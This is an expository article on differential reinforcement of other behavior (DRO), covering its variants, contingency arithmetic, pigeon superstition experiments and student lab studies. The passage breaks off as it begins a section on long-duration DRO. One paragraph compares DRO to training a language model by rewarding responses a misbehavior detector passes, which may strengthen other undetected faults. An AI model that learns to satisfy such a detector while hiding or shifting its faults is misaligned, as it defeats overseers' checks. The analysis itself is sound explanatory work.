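# Differential reinforcement of other behavior and the risk of rewarding whatever else occurs

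## How rewarding the absence of a behavior works

Differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO) is a procedure for reducing an unwanted behavior by giving a reward when that behavior has been absent for a set length of time. Therapists, teachers and animal trainers use it against problems such as self-injury, aggression and thumb-sucking, and experimental psychologists study it with pigeons, mice and university students. Because the reward depends only on the absence of one behavior, it can arrive while the learner is doing something else unwanted. The main worry about DRO is that these rewards make the other unwanted behavior more common.

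### Reinforcement, extinction and the family of procedures

Suppose a boy hits his own head about twice a minute and sometimes screams. When he hits himself, an adult hurries over and talks to him, and over several weeks he hits himself more. The adult's attention is then a *reinforcer*, a consequence that makes the behavior before it more likely in future, and the strengthening is called *reinforcement*. Both terms are defined by effect rather than intention, so a biscuit that doesn't change the boy's behavior is not a reinforcer, even if it is a reward in the everyday sense.

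Another child might hit himself for a different reason. Miller (1995), in the doctoral thesis *An experimental analysis of the momentary DRO schedule*, describes a case in which self-injury reliably gets someone out of an unpleasant situation. Escape is then the reinforcer, and attention may play no part.

Hitting is the *target response*, the behavior that the adults want to reduce. The simplest thing they could do is stop giving the attention that keeps it going. Behavior analysts, the psychologists who study how consequences change behavior, call this *extinction*, and it normally makes the response decline. Adults can still prevent harm while withholding attention. In a classroom example from *Differential Reinforcement*, a teaching page, a boy named Marco throws toys to get attention. His teacher blocks the throws to keep the other children safe, but avoids eye contact and does not speak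 to him.

Extinction removes a source of attention for the boy without replacing it. *Differential reinforcement* adds a reward for something better than the target response. *EBP Brief Packet* (Savage, 2024), a guide for people who work with autistic learners, describes two ways to do this. One is to reinforce the absence or decline of the interfering behavior. The other is to reinforce a behavior that serves the learner better or that cannot happen at the same time as the interfering one.

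For the boy, the second way could mean that the adult comes over when he taps her arm. This is *differential reinforcement of alternative behavior* (DRA), in which the adult reinforces one specified replacement response. If she chose a replacement that he can't do while hitting, such as holding a toy with both hands, behavior analysts would call this reinforcing an incompatible behavior. Under DRO, she comes over when he has gone thirty seconds without hitting, whatever else he did in that time. She could also come over every thirty seconds whether or not he has hit. That is a *response-independent schedule*, which clinicians call noncontingent reinforcement, and some forms of DRO come very close to it.

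Part of DRO's appeal is that it doesn't require a particular behavior, so a learner with few useful skills can earn rewards from the start. *Using Owner Return as a Reinforcer to Operantly Treat Separation-Related Problem Behavior* applies this reasoning to dogs that behaved badly when left alone. The researchers had each owner return, sit down and interact with the dog for a minute if the problem behavior had not occurred. They started every dog on DRO because a dog was more likely to earn a return that way than if it had to perform one particular behavior.

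### Where DRO came from

Miller credits the first description of differential reinforcement of other behavior to Reynolds, who in 1961 was investigating why some behaviors increase as others decrease. Reynolds rewarded pigeons for pecking, then for not pecking, and the pecking fell to a low level. Researchers still cite that work for the definition, including O'Neill, Rey and colleagues (2026) in *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors during differential reinforcement*.

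Animal researchers also called the procedure *omission training* because the reward depends on the learner omitting the response. The name also fits because the experimenter omits, or at least delays, the upcoming reward when the learner responds.

Clinicians began using DRO within a few years. Miller lists a 1965 study that used it to reduce hyperactivity in a child with learning disabilities and a 1966 study of a child who scratched. Later studies applied it to vocal tics, aggression and one adult's smoking. According to a review that Miller cites, by the mid-1990s there were twice as many studies of DRO as of the next most popular treatments for inappropriate behavior.

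In a typical modern use, described in *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring*, researchers worked with autistic children who showed stereotypy (repetitive movements or sounds). A timer went off every 30 seconds, and the child marked on a sheet whether stereotypy had occurred. The child got food and praise if it had not, but nothing if it had, even when the mark was accurate.

### The variants, on one two-minute record

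"Absent for a set time" can mean several things, and how many rewards a learner gets depends on which meaning is used. Suppose the interval is 30 seconds and each reward takes no time to deliver. Over two minutes, the boy hits his head at 0:10 and again at 1:25, and he screams from 0:55 to 1:15.

In *whole-interval* DRO, he has to go the entire interval without hitting. Most uses are *resetting*, meaning that a hit returns the timer to zero and a new 30 seconds begins once the hitting has stopped. In the *non-resetting* form, the timer keeps running after a hit. He doesn't get the reward at the end of that interval, and the next interval starts on schedule.

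*Momentary* DRO is more lenient. The adult checks only at the end of each interval, and the boy gets the reward if he is not hitting himself at that moment.

| Rule | Rewards arrive at | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-interval DRO, resetting | 0:40, 1:10, 1:55 | 3 |
| Whole-interval DRO, non-resetting | 1:00, 2:00 | 2 |
| Momentary DRO | 0:30, 1:00, 1:30, 2:00 | 4 |
| Response-independent, every 30 seconds | 0:30, 1:00, 1:30, 2:00 | 4 |

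On this record, momentary DRO and the plain clock give identical rewards because the boy was never hitting himself at the moment of a check. This will often happen with a brief response. If each hit lasts a second and he hits twice a minute, a check will coincide with a hit about one time in thirty. Miller's experiments compared momentary DRO with the whole-interval form, and the results for momentary DRO were better than one might expect from so weak a requirement.

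The rules also differ in the effect of a second hit. Under the non-resetting rule, a boy who hits himself at the start of an interval loses that interval's reward, but he loses nothing more if he keeps hitting until the interval ends. Under the resetting rule, every hit restarts the interval, so he loses whatever time he has gone without hitting, whether that is two seconds or 29.

Intervals can be *fixed*, such as always 30 seconds, or *variable*, with lengths that vary around an average. Miller's example of a variable schedule with a 30-second standard runs 15 seconds, then 45, then 25. A variable schedule makes it harder for a learner to predict when the reward is due. This matters most for momentary DRO, where a boy with a good sense of time could stop hitting only at the moment of the check. In an *escalating* schedule, the adult keeps the interval the same until the behavior has fallen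 to an agreed level, then lengthens the interval slightly, and repeats this each time the behavior reaches that level again.

All of these forms require some effort from the adult, and the resetting form requires the most. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the adult has to watch constantly for the target response, restart the timer each time it occurs, and remember to deliver a reward when it hasn't occurred. People running DRO rely on a timer because the absence of a behavior doesn't remind them that a reward is due the way an arm-tap would.

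### How long the first interval should be

If the interval is too long, the procedure fails because a child never goes long enough without the target behavior to discover that there is a reward to earn. Practitioners therefore observe the child before treatment, during a *baseline* period, and calculate the average time between instances of the behavior. O'Neill and colleagues note that clinicians and researchers often set the first interval shorter than that average.

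A little arithmetic shows why. If hits come at random at an average rate of $r$ per minute, the chance that a stretch of $t$ minutes contains no hit is

$$P(\text{no hit}) = e^{-rt}.$$

The boy hits himself twice a minute, so $r = 2$. A 30-second interval is half a minute, so $rt = 1$ and the chance that it passes without a hit is $e^{-1}$, about 37%, even before he has learned anything. The average gap between his hits is also 30 seconds. With random responding, an interval equal to the average gap passes without a hit about 37% of the time, whatever the rate.

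Shortening the interval to 15 seconds raises the chance to 61%, and lengthening it to two minutes lowers the chance to about 2%. Under the resetting rule, the average wait for a reward is $(e^{rt}-1)/r$ minutes, or about 19 seconds for the 15-second interval, 52 seconds for the 30-second interval and 27 minutes for the two-minute interval. A therapist who began with two minutes would in effect be running extinction with occasional rewards.

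In practice, hitting is seldom this random. It tends to come in bursts separated by long quiet stretches, which leaves more intervals without hitting than the formula predicts for the same average rate. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to where to start.

Laboratory researchers sometimes base the DRO interval on something other than the time between responses. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, adults clicked a button for points and could earn at most one point every four seconds. The researchers set the DRO interval at two seconds, half that minimum, because an interval based on the time between clicks would have been far too short. Participants could therefore earn points twice as fast by not clicking as they had by clicking.

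### A reward in the middle of a scream

Here is the boy's two-minute record again, under the resetting whole-interval rule that most practitioners use.

| Time | The boy | The adult |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Looks at a book | Starts the 30-second timer |
| 0:10 | Hits his head | Restarts the timer |
| 0:40 | Looks at the book | Gives a reward and restarts the timer |
| 0:55 | Starts to scream | Lets the timer run |
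| 1:10 | Is still screaming | Gives a reward and restarts the timer |
| 1:15 | Stops screaming | Lets the timer run |
| 1:25 | Hits his head | Restarts the timer |
| 1:55 | Looks at the book | Gives a reward |

The adult follows the rule correctly when she rewards the boy mid-scream at 1:10, because he has gone thirty seconds without hitting. The non-resetting and momentary variants would also have rewarded him during this scream, at 1:00, five seconds after it began. She could withhold the reward until he is quiet, but screaming would then become a second target response, and she might still have to reward him while he spits or pinches his sister.

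Textbooks commonly warn that DRO may strengthen other undesirable behavior that happens to be going on when the reward arrives. Miller puts the idea more strongly, writing that all behaviors apart from the target "are effectively reinforced", and says this is why the procedure's name includes the word "other".

The timeline shows that a reward followed a scream, but not that the reward reinforced screaming. Reinforcement means that screaming becomes more likely afterwards, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment. It is easy to confuse *contiguity*, which is closeness in time, with *contingency*, which means that a reward is more likely after the response than otherwise. The scream at 1:10 was closely followed by a reward, but there may have been no contingency, since the reward would have come at 1:10 even if the boy had kept looking at his book.

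If contiguity is enough, a response can grow stronger even when it did nothing to produce the reward. Psychologists call this *adventitious reinforcement*. The classic evidence comes from an experiment by B. F. Skinner, which Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recount in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. Skinner's pigeons got food every 15 seconds whatever they did, and nearly all of them developed some stereotyped habit. Much of the dispute over DRO is about how far that result holds, and for which learners.

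### The dead man test

Behavior analysts' second complaint about rewarding an absence concerns how people word their goals. Ogden Lindsley, a student of Skinner's who founded a method of charting pupils' progress called precision teaching, devised a rule of thumb for this. *Precision Teaching*, an online tutorial from Athabasca University, gives it as "If a dead man can do it, then it ain't behavior." By that rule, neither "not swearing" nor "sitting quietly" is an acceptable description of what a pupil should learn, because a dead man can do both.

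"Going thirty seconds without hitting his head" also fails the dead man test. A dead man would meet that goal in every interval and receive 120 rewards an hour, the maximum on the boy's DRO schedule. He would receive none on the DRA schedule, which rewards tapping the adult's arm. The test shows that DRO doesn't specify what the boy should do instead of hitting his head, so he could get every reward while doing anything else or nothing at all.

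Defining a goal as the absence of a behavior leaves open how to measure it and what the child should do instead. For measurement, Athabasca University's tutorial recommends that the teacher count swearing instead of "not swearing". DRO already takes this approach, since the adult watches for hits. Indiana University's *Process and Standards for Writing Behavioral IEP Goals* (2020), written for teachers who draw up individual education plans, addresses what the child should do. It advises against goals such as "The child will stop hitting" and asks for a positively stated replacement behavior or skill. Following that advice leads a teacher toward differential reinforcement of alternative behavior (DRA).

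Not everyone in the field accepts the test. In 1991 Richard Malott used it to argue that a procedure in which children in the dentist's chair escaped treatment by lying still and quiet was really punishment for moving. Keith Allen, who had helped develop the procedure, and Raymond Miltenberger replied in The ABA Newsletter. They granted that the test was a useful teaching aid because it stops students from trying to "reinforce dry pants" in a toilet-training program. But they argued that lying still is something a living child does, through continuous small adjustments that electrodes on the muscles could record even where an observer sees nothing. They compared the child to a driver on cruise control, who is still driving although his hand rests motionless on the wheel.

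Their objection applies to DRO as well as to dentistry. A boy who goes thirty seconds without hitting himself may be gripping his chair, humming, or sitting on his hands, and a reward could strengthen any of these behaviors. "Not hitting" fails as a description because the person who wrote the goal did not look at what the boy was doing instead.

One paper on the test, in which investigators observed three museum mummies for signs of behavior, is a joke. Critchfield (2024) confirmed this in *A Thought for the Scary Season #3* after several behavior analysts took the paper seriously and wrote to thank him. The test is a convention about wording and is not based on data.

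### Three ways DRO could work

When DRO succeeds and the boy stops hitting himself, at least three processes could be responsible.

If *extinction of the target* explains the change, the child stops hitting because it no longer brings the adult over, as it did before treatment. If *strengthening of other behavior* explains it, the things he was doing when rewards arrived have become more frequent and replaced the hitting. If *loss of reward as a penalty* explains it, he loses a reward he was about to get each time he hits, so DRO works as a mild punishment.

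The penalty is easiest to see in an omission contingency, which *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* defines as an arrangement where a response delays reinforcement. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice learned to press a lever for a pulse of laser light that activated dopamine neurons. The researchers then reversed the rule, so that stimulation came every 10 seconds if a mouse left the lever alone, and a press delayed it by 15 seconds. All the mice soon pressed less. But pressing had also dropped immediately in an earlier session when it produced no stimulation, so it is unclear whether the penalty or extinction caused the later drop. Most successful uses of DRO have the same ambiguity, because practitioners usually withhold the old reinforcer when they introduce the new one.

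The effect on the boy's screaming depends on which explanation is correct. If he stops hitting himself because hitting no longer gets him what it used to, or because he loses rewards for it, his screaming need not change. But if he stops because other behavior has replaced the hitting, he could scream more if the rewards happened to follow screaming.

Developers can train a language model in a similar way, by rewarding each response in which a detector (a classifier, another model or a person checking for misbehavior) finds nothing wrong. As in DRO, the reward depends on the absence of certain behavior, whatever else occurs, so it may also strengthen other faults in the rewarded responses.

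## Animal experiments on accidental reward

Rewarding the boy in the middle of a scream will make him scream more only if rewards strengthen whatever behavior they happen to follow. Psychologists have tested that idea mostly on hungry pigeons, by feeding them at times unrelated to their behavior.

### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner wrote in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) that conditioning takes place "presumably because of the temporal relation only" between response and reinforcer. If so, a reinforcer should work just as well when it follows a response by coincidence.

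Skinner kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a habit so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these habits to a noticeable degree before the regular feeding began.

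Skinner explained these habits by a feedback loop. A bird happens to be turning when the food hopper appears, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the hopper appears again. Many turns go unrewarded in between, which weakens the habit, so the loop works only if the next feeding comes soon enough. Skinner found an interval of 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so.

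One bird kept up a habit even with a minute between feedings. The habit began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner stood the bird on a drum-like sensor that counted the hops, then stopped the food. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. When he restarted the timed feedings, the hopping came back. He stopped the food once more, and when feeding resumed, the bird began walking around the cage and never hopped again. One would expect a new habit after a fresh start if the first had arisen by chance.

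The hopping record is the only quantitative evidence in Skinner's paper. Almost everything else in it is anecdotal, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*. Skinner himself described the same ritual in two of the six birds.

### What other observers saw

Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment and kept far more detailed records. They fed four pigeons on a timer, every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds in others. An observer sorted the birds' behavior into 16 categories and pressed a button for each one, recording what each bird did in every second after a feeding.

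With training, the birds' behavior settled into a regular order. Soon after eating, they circled, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor or moved along the wall, with activities varying from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird began a single activity that usually continued until the food came. In all four birds, that activity eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food hopper.

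Skinner's account has more difficulty explaining how the birds came to peck than the fact that they all did. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. Food followed that behavior more often than any other, so the feedback loop should have strengthened it. Instead, the birds abruptly stopped and began to peck. One of them switched between its seventh and eighth sessions. It had never pecked in an earlier session, so food could not have reinforced pecking by accident before the switch.

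Staddon and Simmelhag thought the birds were mostly responding as pigeons do to food, but before it arrived, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before they were fed. They granted that this could not explain everything, because Skinner and others had seen habits other than pecking last for considerable periods.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments to find out why the two earlier reports differed. They used a chamber about 80 centimeters across, large enough to show where a bird chose to be, and fed the birds every 15 seconds in most of the experiments. Every three seconds, observers noted what each bird was doing.

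The four birds in the first experiment behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then came back to the wall that held it and stepped from side to side, bumped it with their breasts, bobbed their heads and swung their necks until the food arrived. This pattern appeared within the first two days. The shared routine included most of Skinner's rituals. None of the four birds pecked the wall, but in later experiments Timberlake and Lucas saw some pecking in one of four birds of another breed and in two of four birds that they trained for 50 days.

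Timberlake and Lucas suspected that Skinner had concentrated on how the birds differed. He may also have watched early in training, when the birds' behavior could have been more varied, though Timberlake and Lucas said they had no strong evidence for this.

Similar behavior across birds counts against Skinner's theory but does not rule it out, so they also tested the feedback loop directly. They spent three days rewarding two birds for pecking the hopper wall and two for turning in circles, then gave all four food on a timer, regardless of what they did. Under Skinner's theory, food should often have arrived while a bird that turned most of the time was turning, which would have sustained the habit. But pecking and turning both faded quickly, and the usual behavior at the wall replaced them.

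Another experiment repeated Skinner's test of stopping and restarting the food. After 12 sessions without food, four birds stood motionless for nearly the whole session. When feeding resumed, they went back to the same behavior at the wall, whereas Skinner's hopping bird had eventually developed a new behavior.

Timberlake and Lucas then made food depend on staying near the hopper wall. If accidental rewards had been maintaining the behavior there, reliable rewards should have increased it sharply. The birds showed no consistent change when the rate of feeding was held constant.

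They concluded that regular feeding brings out parts of the pigeon's natural foraging behavior. To check, they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of four birds then walked in circles around the center with their heads down, like pigeons searching the ground for scattered grain. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a later comparison of species that fits this account. Ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much as pigeons do when fed on a timed schedule, while chickens did little except scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging.

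Rewards had some influence in these experiments too. The birds that had learned to turn moved about more in later sessions than the birds that had learned to peck. Timberlake and Lucas also admitted that they could not disprove a compromise, in which food first brings out the behavior and accidental rewards then maintain it. They thought this unlikely because the accidental rewards would differ from bird to bird, which should have made the birds less alike over time, but the observers had the impression that the birds grew more alike.

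Skinner stood by his observations in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, saying he is "quite sure" of what he saw and has repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. His audiences may well have seen a striking ritual each time, but only systematic records of many birds can show whether a ritual is peculiar to one of them. Accidental reward also still has supporters. Animals on intermittent feeding schedules often drink to excess or run in a wheel between meals, and Rick et al. (2018) describe theories in which reinforcement controls such behavior, even though the activities peak well before the next meal arrives.

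### Contiguity without contingency

Skinner's feedback loop needs only contiguity. Ingvarsson and Fernandez argue that contiguity is not enough without a contingency.

Part of their case comes from pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food. Experimenters then delivered the food at similar intervals whether or not the birds pecked. The birds were still pecking when the schedule changed, so pecks and food continued to coincide, and on Skinner's account the pecking should have lasted. In many experiments it declined, often almost to zero. Where pecking did persist, colored lights often came on before the food. A lit key that reliably precedes food will make a pigeon peck it even if each peck cancels the food, so those results may have nothing to do with accidental reward.

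More direct evidence comes from experiments using a *neutral contingency*. Researchers still deliver rewards soon after the response, but make them equally likely when the learner has not responded. This removes the contingency while preserving the contiguity. Responding can then fall, which should not happen if a reward strengthens whatever it follows.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez propose that rewards often change behavior by inducing it. Food prompts an animal to search and eat, and attention prompts a child to look, approach and talk, whatever either was doing just before. They cite a study of three-month-old infants in which adults gave social stimulation either after the babies made sounds or regardless of whether they did, and the babies vocalized at about the same rate. In a second experiment, the adults required five seconds without a sound before each delivery, and this form of DRO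 also produced as much vocalizing as response-independent stimulation. The stimulation seems to have prompted the babies to vocalize even when vocalizing delayed it.

Induction is a different reason for a therapist to worry about the boy's screaming. Ingvarsson and Fernandez warn that a reward can induce undesirable behavior if the two have occurred together in the past. If screaming used to bring the adult over, her arrival under DRO might cause more screaming, even if she never arrives during a scream.

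Their review also presents evidence that this seldom causes serious trouble. They quote an anecdote about a behavior analyst who attended a 1997 conference session on response-independent rewards and objected that the approach was unrealistic, apparently because such rewards were bound to reinforce problem behavior. Since then, a meta-analysis of single-case studies has found large reductions in problem behavior under these schedules. In the few cases where researchers suspected that accidental rewards were maintaining a problem, the effect reversed quickly once they withheld any reward due within a few seconds of the behavior.

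When researchers looked for accidental strengthening of other behavior, including in students, they found it rarely and it did not last. This evidence is limited because they recorded only a few kinds of behavior, which they had chosen in advance. Ingvarsson and Fernandez know of no applied study that recorded a wider range, and they recommend borrowing the *ethogram*, an inventory of everything an animal does, from zoology. Without such an inventory, a researcher who counts self-injury and compliance could easily miss an increase in spitting.

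### Calculating the contingency

One can put a number on the difference between contiguity and contingency. *Contingency strength* is the chance of a reward given the response, minus the chance of a reward without it:

$$\text{contingency strength} = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{response}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no response}).$$

The measure of contingency between a response and reward runs from −1 to +1. When rewards depend only on time, it is zero for every response, because nothing the learner does changes the probability of a reward. In samples of a few minutes, it will differ from zero by chance, and Skinner's feedback loop depends on these chance deviations.

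DRO is different because one response does change the chance of a reward. Suppose a therapist uses momentary DRO to reduce a child's rocking, which fills 40% of his time. She checks at moments he can't predict and rewards him if he isn't rocking. He also screams 20% of the time, and is just as likely to scream while rocking as while sitting still.

Now suppose another child sucks his thumb 40% of the time and screams 20% of the time, but never does both at once, because he takes his thumb out to scream. His therapist checks for thumb-sucking in the same way. The table gives the average result of 100 checks on each child.

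| At the moment of the check | Target is rocking | Target is thumb-sucking |
|---|---|---|
| Target and screaming together | 8 | 0 |
| Screaming only | 12 | 20 |
| Target only | 32 | 40 |
| Neither | 48 | 40 |
| Chance of reward if screaming | 12/20 = 0.6 | 20/20 = 1.0 |
| Chance of reward if not screaming | 48/80 = 0.6 | 40/80 = 0.5 |
| Contingency strength for screaming | 0 | +0.5 |

The child who rocks gets 12 rewards in the middle of a scream, but his chance of a reward is 60% whether or not he screams. If those rewards make him scream more, it will be because of contiguity alone, which the pigeon experiments suggest has a weak effect.

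The child who sucks his thumb gets a reward every time the therapist checks during a scream, and only half the time when she checks at any other moment. Although nobody intended to reward screaming, the rewards are not accidental in Skinner's sense, because they follow from the rule and will continue as long as screaming takes the place of thumb-sucking.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of time that the target fills, $s$ the share that screaming fills, and $q$ the share of screaming time during which the target is also going on. The contingency strength for screaming is then

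$$\frac{p-q}{1-s}.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$, this gives zero when $q = 0.4$ and +0.5 when $q = 0$, as in the table. If the first child did 80% of his screaming while rocking, the result would be −0.5, and DRO for rocking would tend to discourage screaming too. An unwanted behavior that usually accompanies the target is therefore less concerning than one that replaces it.

The same calculation applies to good behavior. If the second child spent 20% of his time holding a toy in both hands, which also keeps his thumb out of his mouth, the contingency strength for holding the toy would be +0.5, the same as for screaming. DRO favors both equally, but less so as thumb-sucking declines. Once thumb-sucking has fallen to 5% of the child's time, with screaming still at 20%, the contingency strength for screaming is only about +0.06, because he gets a reward at nearly every check whatever he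 does. Any systematic push toward screaming would therefore be strongest at the start of treatment.

A whole-interval rule complicates the calculation because the reward depends on everything the child did during the interval. A long scream that keeps his thumb out of his mouth for 30 seconds helps him earn the reward, but a short scream between two bouts of thumb-sucking doesn't.

Even if the contingency between screaming and reward is positive, the child may not scream more. He might find another way to keep his thumb out of his mouth, or the reward might matter too little to him. Experiments that deliver food by the clock cannot settle whether he will scream more, because the food comes regardless of what the animal does, so the contingency strength is zero for every response. They test accidental reward, whereas a behavior that displaces the target under DRO makes the reward more likely.

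### When animals earn food by not responding

One of Timberlake and Lucas's nine experiments used what was in effect a non-resetting DRO schedule, with the usual behavior at the wall as the target response. They fed four new pigeons every 15 seconds, but skipped a feeding if the bird had been in a small area in front of the hopper at any time after the first three seconds of the interval.

All four birds developed the target response, even though it lost them food. One soon stopped and stood almost still, off to one side. Two others responded less over the days and began circling and bobbing their heads toward the middle of the chamber. The fourth kept stepping and bobbing at the wall.

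Any behavior that kept a bird out of the forbidden area would have earned food, so preening or flapping would have worked as well as circling. Yet the birds turned to behavior that other pigeons had already shown when food came on a timed schedule. Timberlake and Lucas took this as a sign that food-related behavior forms a limited hierarchy, in which a predictable second choice appears when the first stops earning food. The evidence is only suggestive because there were just four birds. If the finding holds more widely, the behavior that replaces a target under DRO will often be something the learner already does around that kind of reward, and an observer who watches beforehand will have a fair chance of guessing it.

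Davis and Bitterman (1971), in *Differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO)*, compared DRO with free food in rats. All the rats first learned to press a lever that produced food about every 30 seconds on average. One group then moved to DRO with a ten-second interval. The other group, a yoked control, got food just as often and with the same spacing, but did not have to stop pressing.

Pressing fell faster and further in the DRO group. Davis and Bitterman got the same result when they retrained both groups to press and repeated the comparison with a 30-second requirement, alternating those sessions daily with sessions in which pressing produced food again.

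They attributed the difference largely to accidental reward in the control group, which kept those rats pressing the lever. The control rats had just spent days or weeks pressing for food and still pressed often, so free food sometimes arrived just after a press. If a rat pressed 20 times a minute at random, for example, the chance that a given piece of food would arrive within one second after a press would be $1-e^{-1/3}$, or about 28%. For a DRO rat that chance was zero, since the rule never allowed food within ten seconds of a press.

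Accidental reward was therefore most likely to strengthen the response that the rats were already making most often, which was the target. A therapist who gives a child attention at set times will sometimes give it just after the child has hit himself. DRO has the advantage of preventing this.

The drop in pressing is better established than its explanation. Food had accompanied pressing throughout the rats' training, so its arrival might have prompted the control rats to press, through the kind of induction that Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe. Also, only the DRO rats faced a penalty for pressing, which could account for some of the gap between the groups even if accidental reward had no effect.

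Davis and Bitterman also watched what the DRO rats did instead of pressing the lever. All of them came to wait at the food cup in the same distinctive way. If accidental rewards had selected the new behavior, different rats would probably have settled on different habits, as Skinner's pigeons seemed to. A rat waiting at the cup is not pressing the lever, so DRO would have rewarded waiting systematically. A hungry rat is also likely to stay near the place where food appears. Davis and Bitterman found no direct evidence that the waiting helped to reduce the pressing.

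Their yoked control did rule out some explanations. Both groups got the same amount of food with the same spacing, so the DRO rats did not press less because they were fuller or because food excited them more. Presses had stopped producing food in both groups, so extinction can't explain the difference either. That leaves the DRO requirement itself, which keeps food from closely following a press, makes each press delay the next food, and favors any behavior that keeps the rat away from the lever. A yoked control has none of these features, so comparing it with DRO measures only their combined effect. The comparison can show whether DRO strengthened some other behavior only if the experimenter counts that behavior in both groups.

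Pigeons also respond to a requirement not to peck. In *Positive Reinforcement and the Elimination of Reinforced Responses*, Zeiler (1976) kept rewarding pigeons with food for pecking a key on a fixed-interval schedule, in which the first peck after a set time produces food. He also gave them extra food, either for not pecking or on a timer regardless of what they did. Food for not pecking reduced pecking more than a matched amount of free food did. Pecking still produced food throughout, so the birds were not undergoing extinction. They pecked less because pecking lost them the extra food, because other behavior was earning it, or both.

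Hudnall (2015), in *Resurgence of Lever Pressing During a DRO Challenge*, gave rats a second unwanted behavior that could be measured, which Davis and Bitterman's rats and Zeiler's pigeons did not have. The rats first earned food for every 20 presses of the left of two levers. Later, when Hudnall put the right lever on DRO, the rats went back to pressing the left one many times. Hudnall suggested accidental reward as a possible cause. The DRO rule could also have rewarded the old response systematically, since a rat pressing the left lever is not pressing the right one. But the rats might have gone back to the left lever even if DRO had never rewarded them there, because an old response can return merely when a newer one stops producing food, which psychologists call *resurgence*.

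## Laboratory experiments with students and children

Researchers have counted both the target behavior and other behavior in computer tasks with university students and in an experiment with children. Pressing buttons for points is very different from hitting and screaming, but an experimenter can record every press and compare DRO with conditions that omit one of its parts.

### A second button that earns nothing

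In the usual task, a student earns points by pressing one of two buttons on a screen, which is the target response. Once the student is pressing steadily, the experimenter switches to DRO without announcing it. The student then earns points only by leaving the target button alone for a set time. No rule gives points for pressing the other button, but the student is free to press it while waiting, just as the boy was free to scream.

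The task can test reinforcement only if students want the points. O'Neill and colleagues checked this for three minutes before starting the experiment with students described in the first section. Each click on a black button earned a point, and clicks on a red button earned nothing. A student's data counted only if the student was clicking black more often by the last minute, and all the students met this criterion. The three highest scorers also won $50, $30 and $20. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier DRO experiments for this incentive.

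In *Differential reinforcement of other behavior increases untargeted behavior* (2015), Jessel, Borrero and Becraft gave 13 students a two-response task. They compared DRO with extinction, in which target presses no longer earned anything, and with a fixed-time schedule, in which rewards came at set times whatever the student did. The program gave no signal when the rule changed.

All 13 students pressed the other button more than the target button during at least one exposure to DRO. In extinction, presses on the other button rose slightly, but their overall rate never exceeded that of presses on the target button. Under the fixed-time schedule, seven of the 13 students never pressed the other button.

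Every student showed the effect, but the criterion was lenient. A student met it by pressing the other button more than the target, which can happen because presses on the other button rise, target presses fall, or both. For example, a student might press the target 60 times a minute and the other button twice. If DRO cuts target presses to one a minute and leaves the other button at two, the student meets the criterion although neither response has increased. A student who met it in a single exposure also counts the same as one who met it every time. Jessel, Borrero and Becraft were more cautious in their conclusion than in their title, writing that the findings give "some support" to the idea that DRO strengthens other responses.

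A reward can only strengthen a response that occurs. Seven students never pressed the other button on the fixed-time schedule, so no reward could have followed such a press. The comparison therefore did not test accidental reward for these students, and their results are not evidence that rewards alone fail to strengthen whatever they follow.

Even students who press the other button now and then would rarely be rewarded just after a press. If a student presses it twice a minute at random, the chance that a given reward will arrive within one second after a press is $1-e^{-2/60}$, or about 3%. Over 20 rewards, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about 49%. Accidental reward is more likely to strengthen responses that are already common, like the lever pressing of Davis and Bitterman's control rats, so something else probably has to get people pressing the other button first.

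### The same rewards without the requirement

A fixed-time schedule has no requirement to stop pressing, but it may also differ from DRO in how many rewards it delivers and when. Catalina Rey and colleagues used a yoked control to address this in *The role of adventitious reinforcement during differential reinforcement of other behavior* (2020), as Davis and Bitterman had done with rats.

Their students chose between two options on a computer and earned rewards for the target response on a *variable-ratio* schedule, which gives a reward after an unpredictable number of responses. The researchers then compared DRO with extinction or with a yoked variable-time schedule, in which rewards came at irregular times matched to those under DRO, regardless of what the student did. DRO produced the least target responding and the most responding on the other option.

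This is better evidence than Jessel, Borrero and Becraft could offer. Students in the yoked condition got matched rewards, so rewards alone do not explain the extra responding under DRO. Extinction also ended rewards for the target response but produced less responding on the other option than DRO did, so losing those rewards doesn't fully explain the increase either. The increase seems to depend on combining rewards with a requirement not to make the target response.

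DRO's requirement that students not press the target could increase other responding without strengthening it. A student in the yoked condition who keeps pressing the target still gets rewards at unpredictable moments, often just after a press. This feels much like the earlier variable-ratio schedule, so the student has little reason to stop, and pressing the target leaves less time for the other button. DRO may have led to more presses on the other button partly because students who stopped pressing the target had nothing else to do.

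The DRO requirement could also systematically reward the other response, as it did for the child who took his thumb out of his mouth to scream. A student with one mouse can't click on both options at once, so clicking on the other option helps to meet the requirement.

### A rise that fades

If other behavior replaces the target because rewards have strengthened it, the other behavior should still occur after a longer period of DRO. Rey, Betz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adventitious reinforcement during long-duration DRO exposure*. They again offered students two options, rewarded the target on a variable-ratio schedule, and compared DRO with yoked variable-time rewards or extinction.

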